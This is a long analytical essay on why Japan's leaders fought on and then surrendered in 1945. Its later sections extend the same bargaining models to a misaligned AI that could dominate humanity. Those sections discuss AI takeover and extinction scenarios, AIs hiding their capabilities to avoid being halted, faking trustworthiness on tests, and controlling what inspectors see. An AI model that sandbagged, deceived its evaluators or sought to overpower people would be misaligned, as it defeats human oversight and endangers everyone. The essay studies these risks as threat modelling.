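Japan's civilian leaders hoped to get better terms without the battle. On July 10 they decided to send Prince Konoe Fumimaro, a former prime minister, to ask the Soviet Union, which was still neutral in the Pacific, to mediate. The army supported the approach mainly because it needed the Soviets to stay out of the war while it fought the Americans, and it was prepared to give up Manchuria in return.

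Stalin had already promised the Allies that he would attack Japan. Japan's ambassador in Moscow, Sato Naotake, did not know this, but he ridiculed the idea that the Soviets would make an effort to help Japan. He also told Togo that a government serious about peace had to state its terms. Togo could not, because Japan's leaders had never agreed on any.

Army intelligence officers had better information than the Melians had about Sparta, but their superiors ignored it. The General Staff knew that the Soviets had been moving troops and tanks east for months. At a meeting in late July, one colonel estimated that an attack might come as early as August 10. Another, who headed the war policy section, said Stalin was not stupid enough to attack so soon and would wait for the Americans to land. *The Atomic Bombs and the Soviet Invasion* (Hasegawa, 2007) shows that the second view prevailed. It was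 wishful thinking, since the army had no workable plan without Soviet neutrality.

### Unconditional surrender

President Franklin Roosevelt had announced in January 1943 that the Allies would accept only unconditional surrender. Weisiger (2013) argues in *Logics of War* that leaders make this rare demand, and refuse any settlement that leaves the enemy's government in place, when they believe the enemy is aggressive by nature and will break any agreement when convenient. American planners did want the legal authority to remake Japan's politics so that the country could never threaten the peace again.

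The demand for unconditional surrender solved the Americans' commitment problem by making Japan's worse, because a state that surrenders unconditionally has no promise to rely on. Japan's leaders most wanted to protect the *kokutai*, or "national polity", a loose term for a political order with the emperor at its center. In June they had narrowed their official war aims to preserving it and defending the homeland. If Japan surrendered unconditionally, the Allies might abolish the throne or put Hirohito on trial.

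On July 2 Secretary of War Henry Stimson gave Truman a draft ultimatum that would have let Japan keep its emperor. Truman and Secretary of State James Byrnes took the clause out, fearing that the Japanese military would read it as weakness and hold out for more. Stimson and the diplomat Joseph Grew said after the war that an early promise might have shortened it.

The intercepted cables give some support to Truman and Byrnes. In mid-July Sato advised Togo that the best Japan could hope for was unconditional surrender with the imperial house preserved, and Togo rejected even that. Frank thinks any American who read the exchange had to conclude that a promise about the throne would not end the war. But Togo was answering his own ambassador while he still hoped to get better terms through Moscow, so his reply doesn't show how he would have responded to a public American promise without the hope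 of Soviet mediation. Chijiwa, in *Reconsidering the Atomic Bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki by the United States*, doubts that the promise would have been enough on its own, but thinks it might have worked if Stalin had also signed the ultimatum or the Allies had delivered it through diplomatic channels.

### The army's power and its honor

Six men had to agree before Japan could surrender. Prime Minister Suzuki Kantaro, Togo, and Navy Minister Yonai Mitsumasa leaned toward peace, but Army Minister Anami Korechika, Umezu, and the navy's chief of staff, Toyoda Soemu, did not. Besides preserving the emperor's position, these three wanted Japan to avoid occupation, disarm its own forces, and hold any war crimes trials in its own courts.

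All three extra conditions protected the armed forces, and two of them protected the commanders personally. The commanders may have wanted to save themselves, but the men who argued for surrender were also in danger. After the war, the Allies' tribunal in Tokyo sentenced Umezu to life in prison and Togo, who had argued for surrender, to twenty years. Both died in custody. Toyoda was tried separately and acquitted. A ban on occupation might also have protected the throne, since the Allies could hardly depose an emperor without troops in his country.

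Honor appears most clearly as a motive in the diary of Kawabe Torashiro, the army's deputy chief of staff. When he heard on August 9 that the Soviets had attacked, he admitted he had misjudged them and wrote that Japan must fight on "to save the honor of the Yamato race", meaning the Japanese people. That night he wrote that fighting would mean death but peace would mean ruin, and imagined the entire nation dying with its homeland. He gave no military reason to keep fighting. The navy's vice chief of staff, Onishi Takijiro, did promise victory if Japan was willing to sacrifice 20 million lives. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, only one organized Japanese unit surrendered during the Pacific war, a "battalion" of 23 men in New Guinea.

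Kawabe lost his resolve the next day, when he learned that the emperor had decided to accept the Allied terms. He admitted in his diary that he could not have promised victory either, and that only the feeling that he did not want to say "surrender" had driven him. He could have died for the emperor with honor, but he could not have disobeyed him with honor. In the earlier notation, an imperial order sharply lowered s, the loss he suffered by submitting.

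### A gamble or a bargain

Ketsu Go looks like gambling for resurrection by the army, but it could also have been ordinary bargaining. The two call for different behavior.

Suppose a battle on Kyushu had a 20 percent chance of shocking the Americans into terms that left Japan with 0.6 of what was in dispute, and an 80 percent chance of leaving it with nothing. Suppose also that the losses from fighting, measured on the same scale, were 0.20 for Japan and 0.15 for the United States. Japan's expected payoff from the battle would be 0.2 × 0.6 − 0.20 = −0.08. The American expected payoff would be 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.4 − 0.15 = 0.73, so the United States should be willing to leave Japan with up to 0.27 to avoid the battle.

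A government that is bargaining would threaten the battle, ask for terms worth about 0.27 and settle. Those terms are useless to a general who needs 0.6 for his army to survive. He has to fight the battle, because only a bloody success could bring the terms he wants.

Japan's government did not behave like a bargainer. It never told anyone what terms it would accept, even when its own ambassador begged it to, and the army's conditions were far beyond anything the Allies were likely to grant without a battle. But Suzuki and Togo wanted to use the army's remaining strength to get terms before an invasion. Some of the six therefore saw Ketsu Go as a bargaining threat, while for the others it was closer to a gamble, though they seem to have been gambling for the army and the *kokutai* at least as much as for their own careers. Because any one of the six could block a decision, the gamble became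 the country's policy.

### From the Potsdam Declaration to Hiroshima

The United States, Britain and China issued the Potsdam Declaration on July 26. They demanded the unconditional surrender of Japan's armed forces and threatened "prompt and utter destruction", but promised to end the occupation once Japan had a peaceful and responsible government. They did not mention the emperor, and Japanese diplomats noticed that this left open the possibility that he might remain. They also noticed that Stalin had not signed, which encouraged the government to wait for his answer about mediation.

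Suzuki told reporters that he would *mokusatsu* the declaration. The word can mean to ignore something or to withhold comment. The order to use the atomic bombs had gone out on July 25, before the Allies issued the declaration, although many accounts treat Suzuki's remark as the refusal that led to Hiroshima. Chijiwa notes that on August 2 the British Foreign Office still did not regard the remark as Japan's last word.

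An American aircraft dropped the first atomic bomb on Hiroshima on the morning of August 6. Truman's announcement reached Tokyo early the next day. When the cabinet met that afternoon, the army refused to admit the weapon was atomic until its own investigators had reported, and the ministers decided to protest through the Red Cross. Togo cabled Sato to press the Soviets for a reply.

Sato's answer arrived at noon on August 8, saying that Molotov, still the Soviet foreign minister, would see him that evening. Togo went to the palace at 4:40 and discussed the new bomb with the emperor, who said he wanted the war to end as soon as possible. A few hours later in Moscow, Molotov gave Sato a declaration of war instead of an answer about mediation. He promised to let Sato cable the news to Tokyo, but the telegram never left Moscow.

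### August 9 to August 15

Soviet troops crossed into Manchuria in the early hours of August 9, and the government in Tokyo learned of it from a news agency at about four in the morning. The six met that morning and, for the first time, argued about which conditions to attach to the Potsdam terms rather than whether to consider them. Suzuki, Togo and Yonai wanted only a guarantee for the throne, while Anami, Umezu and Toyoda wanted all four conditions. During the meeting they heard that a second atomic bomb had hit Nagasaki, but nobody changed his position.

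The full cabinet could not settle the matter either. Anami told the ministers that the Americans might have a hundred atomic bombs and that Tokyo could be next, but he still wanted to fight. Kido Koichi, the emperor's closest adviser, was at first willing to accept the four conditions. That afternoon Konoe, along with one of the emperor's brothers and a former foreign minister, persuaded him that the Allies would treat the conditions as a rejection, and Hirohito was persuaded too. Frank considers this perhaps the most critical moment.

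Just before midnight the six met again in front of the emperor. By custom he approved what his ministers had already agreed on, but this time Suzuki said they could not agree and asked him to decide. Hirohito chose the single condition, complaining that the defenses at Kujukuri, a beach east of Tokyo, were unfinished and that the military's results never matched its plans.

Japan's cable of August 10 went further, accepting the declaration on the understanding that it did not prejudice the emperor's "prerogatives" as a "Sovereign Ruler". Frank points out that this condition would have given Hirohito authority over the Allied occupation commander and a veto over reforms. Byrnes replied, without accepting or rejecting the condition outright, that the emperor's authority would be "subject to" the Allied commander and that the Japanese people would eventually choose their own form of government.

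Byrnes's answer reached Tokyo on August 12 and divided the leaders again. Anami thought it left the throne unprotected. Suzuki wavered, but decided that the Americans meant no harm. On August 13, Japan's envoy in Sweden cabled that, according to press reports, the United States had overcome Soviet objections to keeping the emperor. Hirohito had already told Anami not to worry, saying he had conclusive proof that the throne was safe. Shoji takes this as a sign that Hirohito had seen intelligence from neutral countries.

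On August 14 Hirohito called the leaders together and told them to accept Byrnes's reply. He said that continuing the war would reduce the whole nation to ashes, but that if some seeds survived, it could at least hope to rebuild. That night a group of mid-ranking officers seized the palace to stop the surrender. Senior officers refused to join them, and the revolt collapsed by morning. At noon on August 15 the radio broadcast the emperor's recorded announcement that the war was ending.

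### The case for the atomic bombs

Historians still disagree about what changed the leaders' minds. Asada Sadao and Frank attribute the change mainly to the atomic bombs. Their best evidence comes from August 8, before the Soviet attack. According to Togo, the emperor said that day that the new weapon made it less and less possible to continue the war. That night Suzuki told his cabinet secretary that he would speak the next day in favor of ending it.

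In December 1945, Suzuki also offered the plausible explanation that the council had prepared for a landing but believed, after the bomb, that the Americans no longer needed to land. If so, the atomic bomb had removed the point of Ketsu Go. The bomb may also have made surrender less shameful. Kido said after the war that the military could save some face by blaming defeat on science instead of a lack of spirit.

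This case is weakest in explaining what the leaders did after Hiroshima. Togo was still pursuing mediation on August 7. Asada relied on a record that placed the emperor's talk with Togo on the morning of August 8, but Hirohito's official annals, published in 2014, put it after Sato's telegram had arrived. Hirohito may therefore have meant that he wanted a quick peace through Moscow. Frank attributes the delay to the military's reasonable doubt that the Americans had more than a few such bombs. But even after Nagasaki removed much of that doubt, Anami still expected an invasion and wanted to fight it.

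Kido's remark about saving face is not very reliable either. He had supported the appeal to Moscow and had reasons to play down its failure. Chijiwa also points out that on August 10 the emperor criticized the military instead of blaming American science.

### The case for the Soviet attack

Hasegawa argues that the Soviet attack mattered more than the bombs. The six did not meet in the three days after Hiroshima, but they met within hours of hearing about the attack on Manchuria. They had put off a decision on the Potsdam terms because they hoped for Soviet mediation. The attack ended that hope and gave them a reason to hurry. On August 13 Suzuki refused a delay because he expected the Soviets to take Hokkaido, the northernmost main island, as well as Manchuria and Korea. He said Japan had to stop while it could still deal with the United States. Toyoda later testified that the Soviet attack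 did more than the bombs to hasten the surrender.

*Learning from Truman's Decision* reports that General George Marshall thought a Soviet attack might be decisive, and that Truman wrote in his diary on July 17 that Japan would be finished when it came. Cook reports in *Why Japan Surrendered* that Hasegawa's work persuaded Richard Rhodes, who wrote a well-known history of the atomic bomb, that the two bombings had not driven Japan's decision to surrender.

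Some of this evidence is less clear than it looks. Suzuki had asked for a council meeting before the Soviet attack, so the fact that it met on August 9 proves little. Much of the military testimony dates from years later, and Kawabe, whom Hasegawa quotes at length, said he could not tell whether the atomic bomb or the Soviet attack had been more decisive. Frank also notes that the first reports from Manchuria listed three Soviet infantry divisions when there were fifteen. Hasegawa answers that the political effect of the attack did not depend on its size. That is convincing, but it implies that the important event was Stalin's refusal to mediate, a point Chijiwa makes. A plain no from Molotov might have been enough without an attack.

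In his broadcast to the public, the emperor mentioned the "cruel bomb" but not the Soviets. Two days later, he gave his soldiers and sailors the Soviet attack as a reason to stop fighting and did not mention the bomb. He chose each argument for its audience, so the speeches do not show which event counted more in the decision to surrender.

### The case for the failed defense plan

Robert Pape proposed a third answer in a 1993 article, "Why Japan Surrendered". He argued that Japan's leaders surrendered when they realized they could not hold the home islands, because the blockade, the threat of invasion and the rout in Manchuria had ruined their strategy. In his view, they would have surrendered at about the same time without the atomic bombs or the firebombing of Japan's cities.

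The emperor's words are good evidence for this. When he first intervened, he talked about unfinished defenses and missing equipment. Asada and Frank cite a diary in which he also mentions the atomic bomb, but the diarist was not in the room, and Hasegawa says none of those present remembered the emperor mentioning the bomb.

However, Hirohito had known about the shortages since June, so they do not explain why he acted in August. The beach he complained about was also near Tokyo, where the Americans did not plan to land until March 1946. They planned to land first on Kyushu, where the defenses were strong enough to alarm American commanders. His words are better evidence that he no longer trusted the army than that its plan had failed.

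*The Winning Weapon?* (Wilson 2007) argues that Japan had two plans, mediation and a decisive battle, and that both could still have worked after Hiroshima but neither could after the Soviets invaded. This is clearly right about mediation. It is less certain about the battle, because Umezu insisted even on the night of August 9 that the Soviet attack did not invalidate his plans to defend the homeland.

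The Soviet attack seems to best explain why all six leaders turned to the Potsdam terms that morning. But it came three days after one atomic bomb and hours before another. Hasegawa accepts in a reply published by History News Network that Hiroshima and the Soviet attack had a cumulative effect. He thinks the Soviet attack alone would almost certainly have ended the war before November, while Asada thinks Japan might have held out longer without the bombs.

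### Why the same goal led to war and then to peace

Japan's leaders could change their decision without changing what they wanted. Suppose a leader values the survival of the throne above everything, including any number of lives. He should surrender when the throne is more likely to survive surrender than continued war. In July he might give it a 50 percent chance under the Potsdam terms and a 60 percent chance if Japan fights on while Moscow mediates, so he fights. After the Soviet attack, fighting on might mean a Soviet occupation, so he lowers the throne's chance under continued war to 20 percent and surrenders, although the Allies have offered nothing new.

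This would explain why mass death had so little effect on the decision. American fire raids killed more than 10,000 people in the eleven days before Hiroshima without changing the government's policy. But even people defending a sacred value have to judge which course is more likely to protect it.

Leaders were also afraid of their own people. Fear for the regime had kept Japan in the war, but as hunger spread it became a reason to end the war. *The Specter of Revolution* describes leaders who believed they were losing at home as well as abroad. Konoe had warned the emperor in February that defeat could bring a communist revolution. On August 12 Yonai called the atomic bombs and the Soviet attack "gifts from the gods", because they let the government stop the war without admitting that it feared trouble at home.

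Anami also wanted to save the throne, but he thought it much less likely to survive an American occupation. Byrnes's reply could not settle that disagreement, since he had promised nothing. But its vagueness allowed Truman to tell Americans that the surrender was unconditional and Suzuki to tell his colleagues that the throne was safe. A clear promise to preserve the throne might have caused trouble in Washington, while refusing outright would probably have kept Japan in the war. The occupation took away Hirohito's political power but left him on the throne, where he remained until he died in 1989.

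The six leaders would probably have stayed deadlocked without the emperor. He could overrule the three who wanted to hold out, and almost all of the army obeyed him, though this was not certain beforehand. Senior commanders in China and Southeast Asia at first said they would not surrender, and it took several days to get them to comply. Anami, the war minister, could have stopped the surrender more easily than the officers who seized the palace, because his resignation would have brought down the cabinet. Instead he signed the document announcing the surrender and killed himself a few hours later.

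## Whether humans could trust a dominant AI's terms

Japan surrendered after an American reply that promised nothing definite about the throne, and it could not have held the Allies to a promise anyway once its army had disarmed. Humanity might one day face a similar choice. A misaligned AI, one whose goals conflict with humanity's, might have a 98 percent chance of winning a war against humans and offer them a tenth of all future resources if they hand over their weapons and give up any means of shutting it down. That is far more than they could expect to win by fighting, but nobody could make the AI keep its word once they had accepted.

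### The bargaining model applied to AI

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Goldstein (2025) argues that humans and AI systems could well go to war even if both act rationally. He starts from Fearon's model, in which some settlement is better for both sides than war, and gives three reasons they might still fail to agree on one.

Humans and an AI may disagree about who would win. Developers measure AI systems with tests, but nobody knows how to turn a multiple-choice score into a chance of victory. There are no earlier wars between humans and AI to learn from, and a biological weapon that kills people might do nothing to a computer. Goldstein also expects humans to be overconfident. People who assume that AI will always be a docile tool in effect put their chance of winning at 100 percent, so they see nothing to bargain about.

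The second reason is a commitment problem. As AI systems improve, humans become relatively weaker, which gives them a reason to attack early. An AI that expects this has a reason to attack first. Goldstein worries most about sudden jumps in ability, because Fearon found that gradual shifts in power need not lead to war. Some compromises would themselves shift power, just as ceding the fortified isthmus would have weakened Finland. For example, an AI would become a little stronger if humans let it improve itself a little, and weaker if it accepted an off-switch.

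Goldstein's third reason concerns how a war would be fought. Enemies often limit a war without discussing it, by stopping at a coastline or refusing to use gas. Schelling called such obvious stopping places focal points. In Goldstein's example, each side gets 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if neither does. A side that fights without limits against a restrained enemy gets 0.3, and the enemy gets nothing. With these payoffs, a side should limit the war only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same.

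Human enemies can expect restraint partly because each has cities and civilians that the other could attack. An AI might have neither, and its data centers might be inside human cities. Goldstein mentions one remedy, which the physicist Leo Szilard proposed in 1955: enemies would publish lists of what they would destroy in retaliation for each attack. In a war with an AI, such a list might match each human city to a cluster of computers.

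### What changes when the AI is dominant

Goldstein leaves the motives of individual leaders out of his argument because he thinks we can say little about them in advance. He also considers only AI systems with roughly human-level power. He thinks bargaining models wouldn't apply to a far stronger system, because it would lose almost nothing by going to war.

A dominant AI, as defined here, is stronger than the systems Goldstein considers, but it could lose a war or take some damage in one, so parts of his argument still apply.

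Shifts in power matter less once the AI is dominant. Humans would then have so little chance of victory that protecting it would not be worth a war, just as the very weak state should hand over its fortified ridge. The danger of a preventive war is therefore greatest before the AI becomes dominant.

The two sides can still reach a deal without focal points. But the lack of them makes defeat worse, since humans could not retaliate in kind for an attack on their cities, and this gives humans a reason to give in.

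Humans could still misjudge their odds. They would also have to judge whether the AI meant to keep its promise, and Goldstein says much less about that. His commitment problem depends on the AI becoming stronger after the deal, but a dominant AI can break its promise even if its power never grows again.

### When defeat and betrayal both mean extinction

The inequality used for Finland can show how much trust humans would need. War is worth p − c − (1 − p)M, and conceding is worth (1 − q)(1 − d) − qL, where q is the chance that the AI breaks its word, and M and L are the further losses from defeat and from betrayal. Suppose that either one would mean extinction, and that extinction is a hundred times as bad as losing everything else in dispute, so M = L = 100. Humans have a 2 percent chance of winning (p = 0.02), fighting does them harm of c = 0.1, and the AI demands nine-tenths of future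 resources (d = 0.9). War is then worth

0.02 − 0.1 − 0.98 × 100 = −98.08,

and conceding is worth

(1 − q) × 0.1 − 100q = 0.1 − 100.1q.

Fighting is the better choice only if q, the chance that the AI breaks its word, is above about 0.981. Humans should therefore accept the offer even if they are 95 percent sure that the AI will betray them.

As in the Finnish example, very large stakes push the threshold toward p, because all that matters then is which choice gives the better chance of survival. When M and L are equal, fighting pays only if

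1 − q < [p(1 + L) − c] / (1 − d + L),

and the right-hand side approaches p as L grows. The size of the offer hardly matters. The threshold is 1.91 percent if the AI offers half of all resources and 1.92 percent if it offers a thousandth.

On the same figures, overconfidence alone would rarely cause this war. People who fully trusted the AI should accept its terms unless they were more than 99 percent sure of winning. But people who wrongly thought they had an even chance of winning would fight unless they thought the AI was more likely than not to keep its word.

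The result depends heavily on some of the assumptions and very little on others:

| Change to the example | Fighting pays if the chance that the AI keeps its word is below |
|---|---|
| None | 2% |
| Life under the AI's terms is half as bad as extinction | 4% |
| The AI has a 10% chance of sparing humans it has defeated | 12% |
| Humans have a 30% chance of winning | 30% |
| The AI has a 50% chance of sparing humans it has defeated | 51% |
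| The AI has a 10% chance of sparing humans it has betrayed, but not those it has defeated | Never |

The most important assumption is that losing a war (L) is exactly as bad as being betrayed (M). Whether it holds depends on why the AI would kill people. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* considers whether AI systems might kill people as a side effect of building industry on a huge scale, for example by boiling the oceans. People would then die whether or not they had fought, so M and L would be about equal. If the AI killed people mainly to end their resistance, those who had already disarmed would be safer than those who fought. Levin, in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, thinks humans would fight back, and expects either relatively few deaths or outright extinction. If fighting makes extinction the more likely outcome, M is above L and humans should not fight.

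Humans might also accept the AI's terms first and fight only if it betrayed them. The AI's demand that they disarm is meant to remove that option, but if fighting would have only a 2 percent chance of success, they would give up little by disarming in exchange for a promise that is even slightly believable.

### Making a deal while humans have leverage

Humans would do better to ask for guarantees before the AI became dominant. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, asks how long humans could expect a good deal from an AI that doesn't care about them. In his model, humans and an AI divide a fixed stock of resources. Humans have leverage if the AI produces less without their labor and infrastructure, or if they can damage the AI when talks fail.

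Let θ be the fraction of its output that the AI could produce without humans, and γ the damage they could do to it, as a fraction of its full output. Let x be the share of resources that humans need to be as well off as they were before AI. The AI will agree to leave them better off than that only if

x < (1 − θ) + γ.

If AI makes the resources people use ten times as productive, people need only a tenth of them, so x = 0.1. A deal is possible as long as the AI would lose 30 percent of its output without humans. If the AI doesn't need humans at all, a deal is possible only if they can destroy more than a tenth of what it can produce. That gets harder as the AI's output grows. An attack that would destroy a fifth of its output today would destroy only a fiftieth once its output had grown tenfold.

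A deal that both sides prefer to fighting could still be bad for humans. Bargaining guarantees each side only what it would get if the talks failed, and an AI that could take people's land and energy can make that outcome much worse for them than life before AI. Humans might then sign a peaceful agreement that left them poorer than if they had never built the AI.

Mohseni also considers a case where humans can halt AI development after a first deal. Suppose halting would give each side a payoff of 1. Continuing would produce a total of 10, but the AI would by then be strong enough to leave humans only 0.5. Humans therefore halt, although both sides would be better off if development continued and humans received 2. Humans would let it continue if they could believe the AI's promise to give them 2.

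The promise is hard to enforce because the AI may later be able to outthink whatever is meant to restrain it. The terms also depend on bargaining, so humans will get weak guarantees if they wait until they have little bargaining power. Mohseni concludes that such commitments are most likely to work if humans secure them before losing their leverage.

Humans may not know how capable an AI is. If they would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, even a well-meaning one has a reason to hide its ability. Mohseni finds that when highly capable AIs are fairly rare, all of them hide their ability as long as they lose less by hiding it than they expect to gain by not being halted. Humans then can't conclude from a poor test result that an AI is weak, or from hidden ability that it has bad intentions.

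Mohseni assumes that AI systems will need humans less and become harder to hurt as they improve. If new kinds of useful human work keep appearing, human leverage could last. Once that leverage is gone, humans depend on how much the AI cares about them. An AI with an open-ended goal might get 99 times as much value from an extra unit of resources as humans would. If it also had all the bargaining power, it would have to give human welfare a weight of 99 percent in its decisions to leave people as well off as before. An AI whose goal could be satisfied would need to care much less about humans to do the same.

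### Refusing to produce

In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, the economist Thompson (2026) is more optimistic. He imagines an AI that gives no weight to human welfare and is too strong for humans to punish, but wants something they make, such as zinc. In his bleakest case, it deals with them only once, so it has no reason to care about their future output, and if they produce a lot of zinc, it takes everything.

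Humans can respond by producing only enough for themselves. Stealing so little isn't worth the AI's effort, so it can either ignore them or pay in advance for zinc they make later. Suppose zinc it has paid for is worth 6 to the AI, and using its time elsewhere is worth 3. The zinc arrives later, so the AI pays only if it values a later gain at least half as much as an immediate one.

Humans don't have to trust the AI in this arrangement, because it does its part first. But they would most want a dominant AI to let them go on living, and it can't do that in advance.

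In another version, people cannot leave a single AI, which expects to deal with them indefinitely. If it took everything now, people would have less reason to produce later. Suppose taking everything would bring the AI 10 now and 1 in every later period, while a moderate tax would bring 6 in every period. The AI would then prefer the tax as long as it valued the next period at least 44 percent as much as this one. Thompson expects a system that can back itself up to be patient, and he warns that designing AI systems to be short-sighted could make them more predatory. He concludes that the worst outcome requires that the AI is impatient, that humans cannot punish it, and that they have no rival AI to flee to.

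His optimism depends on the AI wanting what humans make. He argues that it might want human-made zinc even if it were better at making zinc itself, because its computing power would be more valuable elsewhere. Mohseni replies that human work must also be worth more to the AI than the resources people need. If the AI could use the land and energy that keep people alive to make more zinc than they do, their refusal to produce would be no threat. Similarly, Germany treated occupied Denmark leniently only while Danish cooperation was useful.

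Thompson accepts that a patient AI might enslave people, though he thinks it would feed them and keep them healthy if that made them more productive. He also accepts that a self-sufficient AI could do great harm as a side effect of pursuing its goals, and suggests that humans might pay it to stop, which would require them to have something it wanted.

Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose giving AI systems the right to own property and make contracts, so that humans and AIs both gain from repeated trade. But they too exclude the most capable systems, which "may simply not need anything from humans" (quoted in Mohseni).

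### Reading an AI's intentions

The Finns could judge Stalin in 1939 only by what he said and what he had done. Humans might be able to learn much more about an AI by studying its internal workings and running copies of it through thousands of invented situations, including some in which it seemed to have already won. Center on Long-Term Risk's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* suggests that AI systems might use interpretability tools, designed to reveal what is happening inside a system, to make their commitments to one another verifiable. Humans might use similar tools to check an AI's promises to them.

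The more easily an untrustworthy AI can fake the right answer, the less people learn from a test. Suppose people think an AI is as likely to be trustworthy as not, and a trustworthy AI would always pass the test. If an untrustworthy one would pass 90 percent of the time, a pass should raise their confidence that the AI is trustworthy only from 50 to 53 percent. If an untrustworthy one would pass 10 percent of the time, a pass should raise their confidence to 91 percent.

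A more capable AI is probably better at faking good intentions. Thompson notes that designers cannot yet reliably tell when or why even fairly simple systems will pursue certain goals, and that advanced ones may have strong reasons to hide theirs. Goldstein adds that systems can behave unpredictably in situations unlike those their developers tested. Defeating humanity would be such a situation, and unlike Stalin, the AI would have no record of how it behaved after a victory.

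In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. Spending money to show good intentions proves little, because an aggressive state has even more to gain from avoiding an early attack by its rivals and would spend just as much. A state's aims may also change once it has overwhelming power. An AI could have the same problem, since it might mean its promise today but later change its goals or build a successor that doesn't share them.

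Patell and Guest also consider ways to make betrayal impossible, such as building AI systems that refuse to take part in it. Rivals would then have to check that the known systems would refuse and that there were no secret ones. Patell and Guest say the technology for the first check is still at an early stage, and the second might require tracking large amounts of computing power across a whole country. Humans dealing with a dominant AI would have to do both, because they could not learn about a hidden copy by inspecting a known one.

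An AI might be easier to check than a government, because inspectors could search its internals for hidden plans, which they can't do with a president's brain. But they would have to understand what they found. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) argues that proposals for overseeing AI assume a rough parity between the minds of the overseers and those they oversee. A dominant AI could also control what the inspectors saw, including the results of their own tools.

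So humans could probably learn more about an AI than Finland could about Stalin, but mainly before it became dominant, which is also when the knowledge would be most useful. Humans with a 30 percent chance of winning, or with the power to halt development, should act very differently depending on whether they think the AI has a 20 or an 80 percent chance of keeping its word. In the extinction example, where they have a 2 percent chance of winning, they should accept its terms either way.

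### Whether there would be an offer at all

A dominant AI might never offer terms. If it could take whatever it wanted at almost no risk, it would have no more reason to negotiate with humans than humans have to negotiate with ants. It might not even see itself as being in a conflict. In Redwood Research's example of runaway industry, people die because the AI isn't motivated enough to spend the resources needed to keep them alive.

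The usual reply is that sparing humans would take very little of an AI's resources. A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?*, an online discussion, guesses that killing everyone would increase an AI's resources by somewhere between a billionth and a trillionth. An AI with a 98 percent chance of winning a war would have a 2 percent chance of losing everything. If it could remove that risk by giving up a billionth of its resources, its expected gain would be about 20 million times what it gave up. Only an AI that was almost perfectly certain of victory would have no reason to make the offer.

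An AI that spared people might have to give up more than the resources they use, because it would also have to keep the Earth livable while it built its industry. The same commenter guesses that this would delay the AI by closer to a month than a year, but still puts the chance that a takeover would kill billions of people at around 50 percent.

This reply gives the AI a reason to make an offer, but not to honor it. Once people had disarmed, the 2 percent risk would be gone, and the AI could gain its extra billionth by breaking its word. But if keeping its word means giving up only a billionth, the AI would need only a weak reason to do so. It might care about humans very slightly, or want other AI systems to trust it. Either could easily raise the chance that it keeps its word above 2 percent, which is all the extinction example requires.

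An AI that could get everything it wanted without taking what humans have might leave them alone even without a deal. Mohseni accepts this but points out that an AI with insatiable goals would want humans' resources too.

If the AI wanted those resources and offered nothing, humans would have no limited terms to accept, like the Finns after Stalin recognized Kuusinen's puppet government. In the extinction example, submitting would then be worth −100, while fighting with a 2 percent chance of winning would be worth −98.08, so even that chance would be enough reason to fight.

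## Who would decide for humanity, and what would move them

The calculations so far treat humanity as a single player, but nobody could answer for everyone. Nine states have nuclear weapons, and dozens more have armies, power stations and data centers that a dominant AI might want them to hand over. The leaders of each state would also weigh their own positions, hopes and pride. No government has ever faced such a demand, so predictions of how they would respond rest on analogies with past wars, some data from experiments with small sums of money, and otherwise mostly conjecture.

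### Many governments, one demand

Suppose a dominant AI tells ten armed states to disarm, and each has a 5 percent chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one refuses is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40.

It is therefore quite likely that at least one government will refuse, even if each is unlikely to. A refusal is even more likely if smaller groups can defy the AI without their government's permission. With a hundred army units or data center operators, each with a 1 percent chance of refusing, the chance of at least one refusal is 63 percent. Military commanders have resisted their governments' decisions to stop fighting before. A Danish colonel took his men to Sweden in 1940 instead of obeying the ceasefire, and Japanese commanders in China at first said they would not surrender in 1945.

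But governments would not decide independently. They would see the same news, consult each other and perhaps get advice from the same AI systems. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance of an alarming event, such as proof that the AI has killed people who surrendered. If it happens, each state has an even chance of refusing; otherwise they all accept. Each state still has a 5 percent chance of refusing overall, but the chance that at least one refuses falls from 40 to about 10 percent.

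But when refusals do happen, they come in groups if governments react to the same events. The chance that exactly one state refuses falls from about 32 percent to 0.1 percent, while the chance that five or more refuse together rises from about 1 in 16,000 to 6 percent.

States may also leave the fighting to each other. Denmark regained its freedom because other countries fought, and a government facing an AI might surrender hoping another would win. If a state became more willing to surrender whenever another resisted, the chance of at least one refusal could rise above 40 percent, to at most 50. All these figures are invented, and nobody knows how likely a real government would be to refuse.

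The AI side may be divided too. Goldstein thinks AI systems could go to war without a government of their own. He imagines they would start with strikes at the companies that use them, then pool money and set up police forces to protect each other. The conflict might begin as a civil war, and he worries most about states with weak institutions. If he is right, the first people to choose between fighting and giving in might be the ministers of one fragile government, and the rest of the world would see what happened to them before choosing.

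### Whether one refusal commits the rest

One state can refuse without the others joining the conflict. The Soviet Union invaded Finland in 1939 after it refused Soviet demands, but temporarily left in place the governments of the three Baltic states, which had complied. An AI that punished only the state that refused would give the others a reason to keep complying.

The others would be in more danger if the fighting crossed borders, for example because a state used nuclear weapons or the AI released a disease. The AI might also decide it could no longer trust anyone's surrender.

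In the extinction example, where humans have a 2 percent chance of winning a war, a state that gives the AI a 5 percent chance of keeping its word should surrender. Now suppose another state refuses, and there is a chance v that the AI responds by attacking everyone. Surrender then gives a survival chance of

0.05 × (1 − v),

which is below 2 percent if v is above 60 percent. One refusal can therefore make fighting the better choice for states that would have preferred to surrender. But if they give the AI a 50 percent chance of keeping its word, v has to be above 96 percent, so a fairly trustworthy AI would have much less reason to fear that one refusal would spread.

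### What submission would do to leaders

A dominant AI might keep governments in place to help control people, much as Germany did in Denmark. It might also remove anyone who could organize resistance. A leader who gave in might lose office to his own army or public before the AI could protect him.

In one respect, leaders should be less tempted to gamble than in past wars. The Kaiser lived comfortably for more than twenty years after Germany's defeat, but if losing means extinction, a leader dies with everyone else. The earlier condition for settling was r > p + (1 − p)b. If a leader has a 2 percent chance of saving his position by fighting (p = 0.02) and would die in a defeat (b = 0), he settles as long as life after settling, allowing for the risk of betrayal, is worth more to him than 2 percent of the value of keeping his office. He would gamble only if submitting were almost as bad for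 him as dying.

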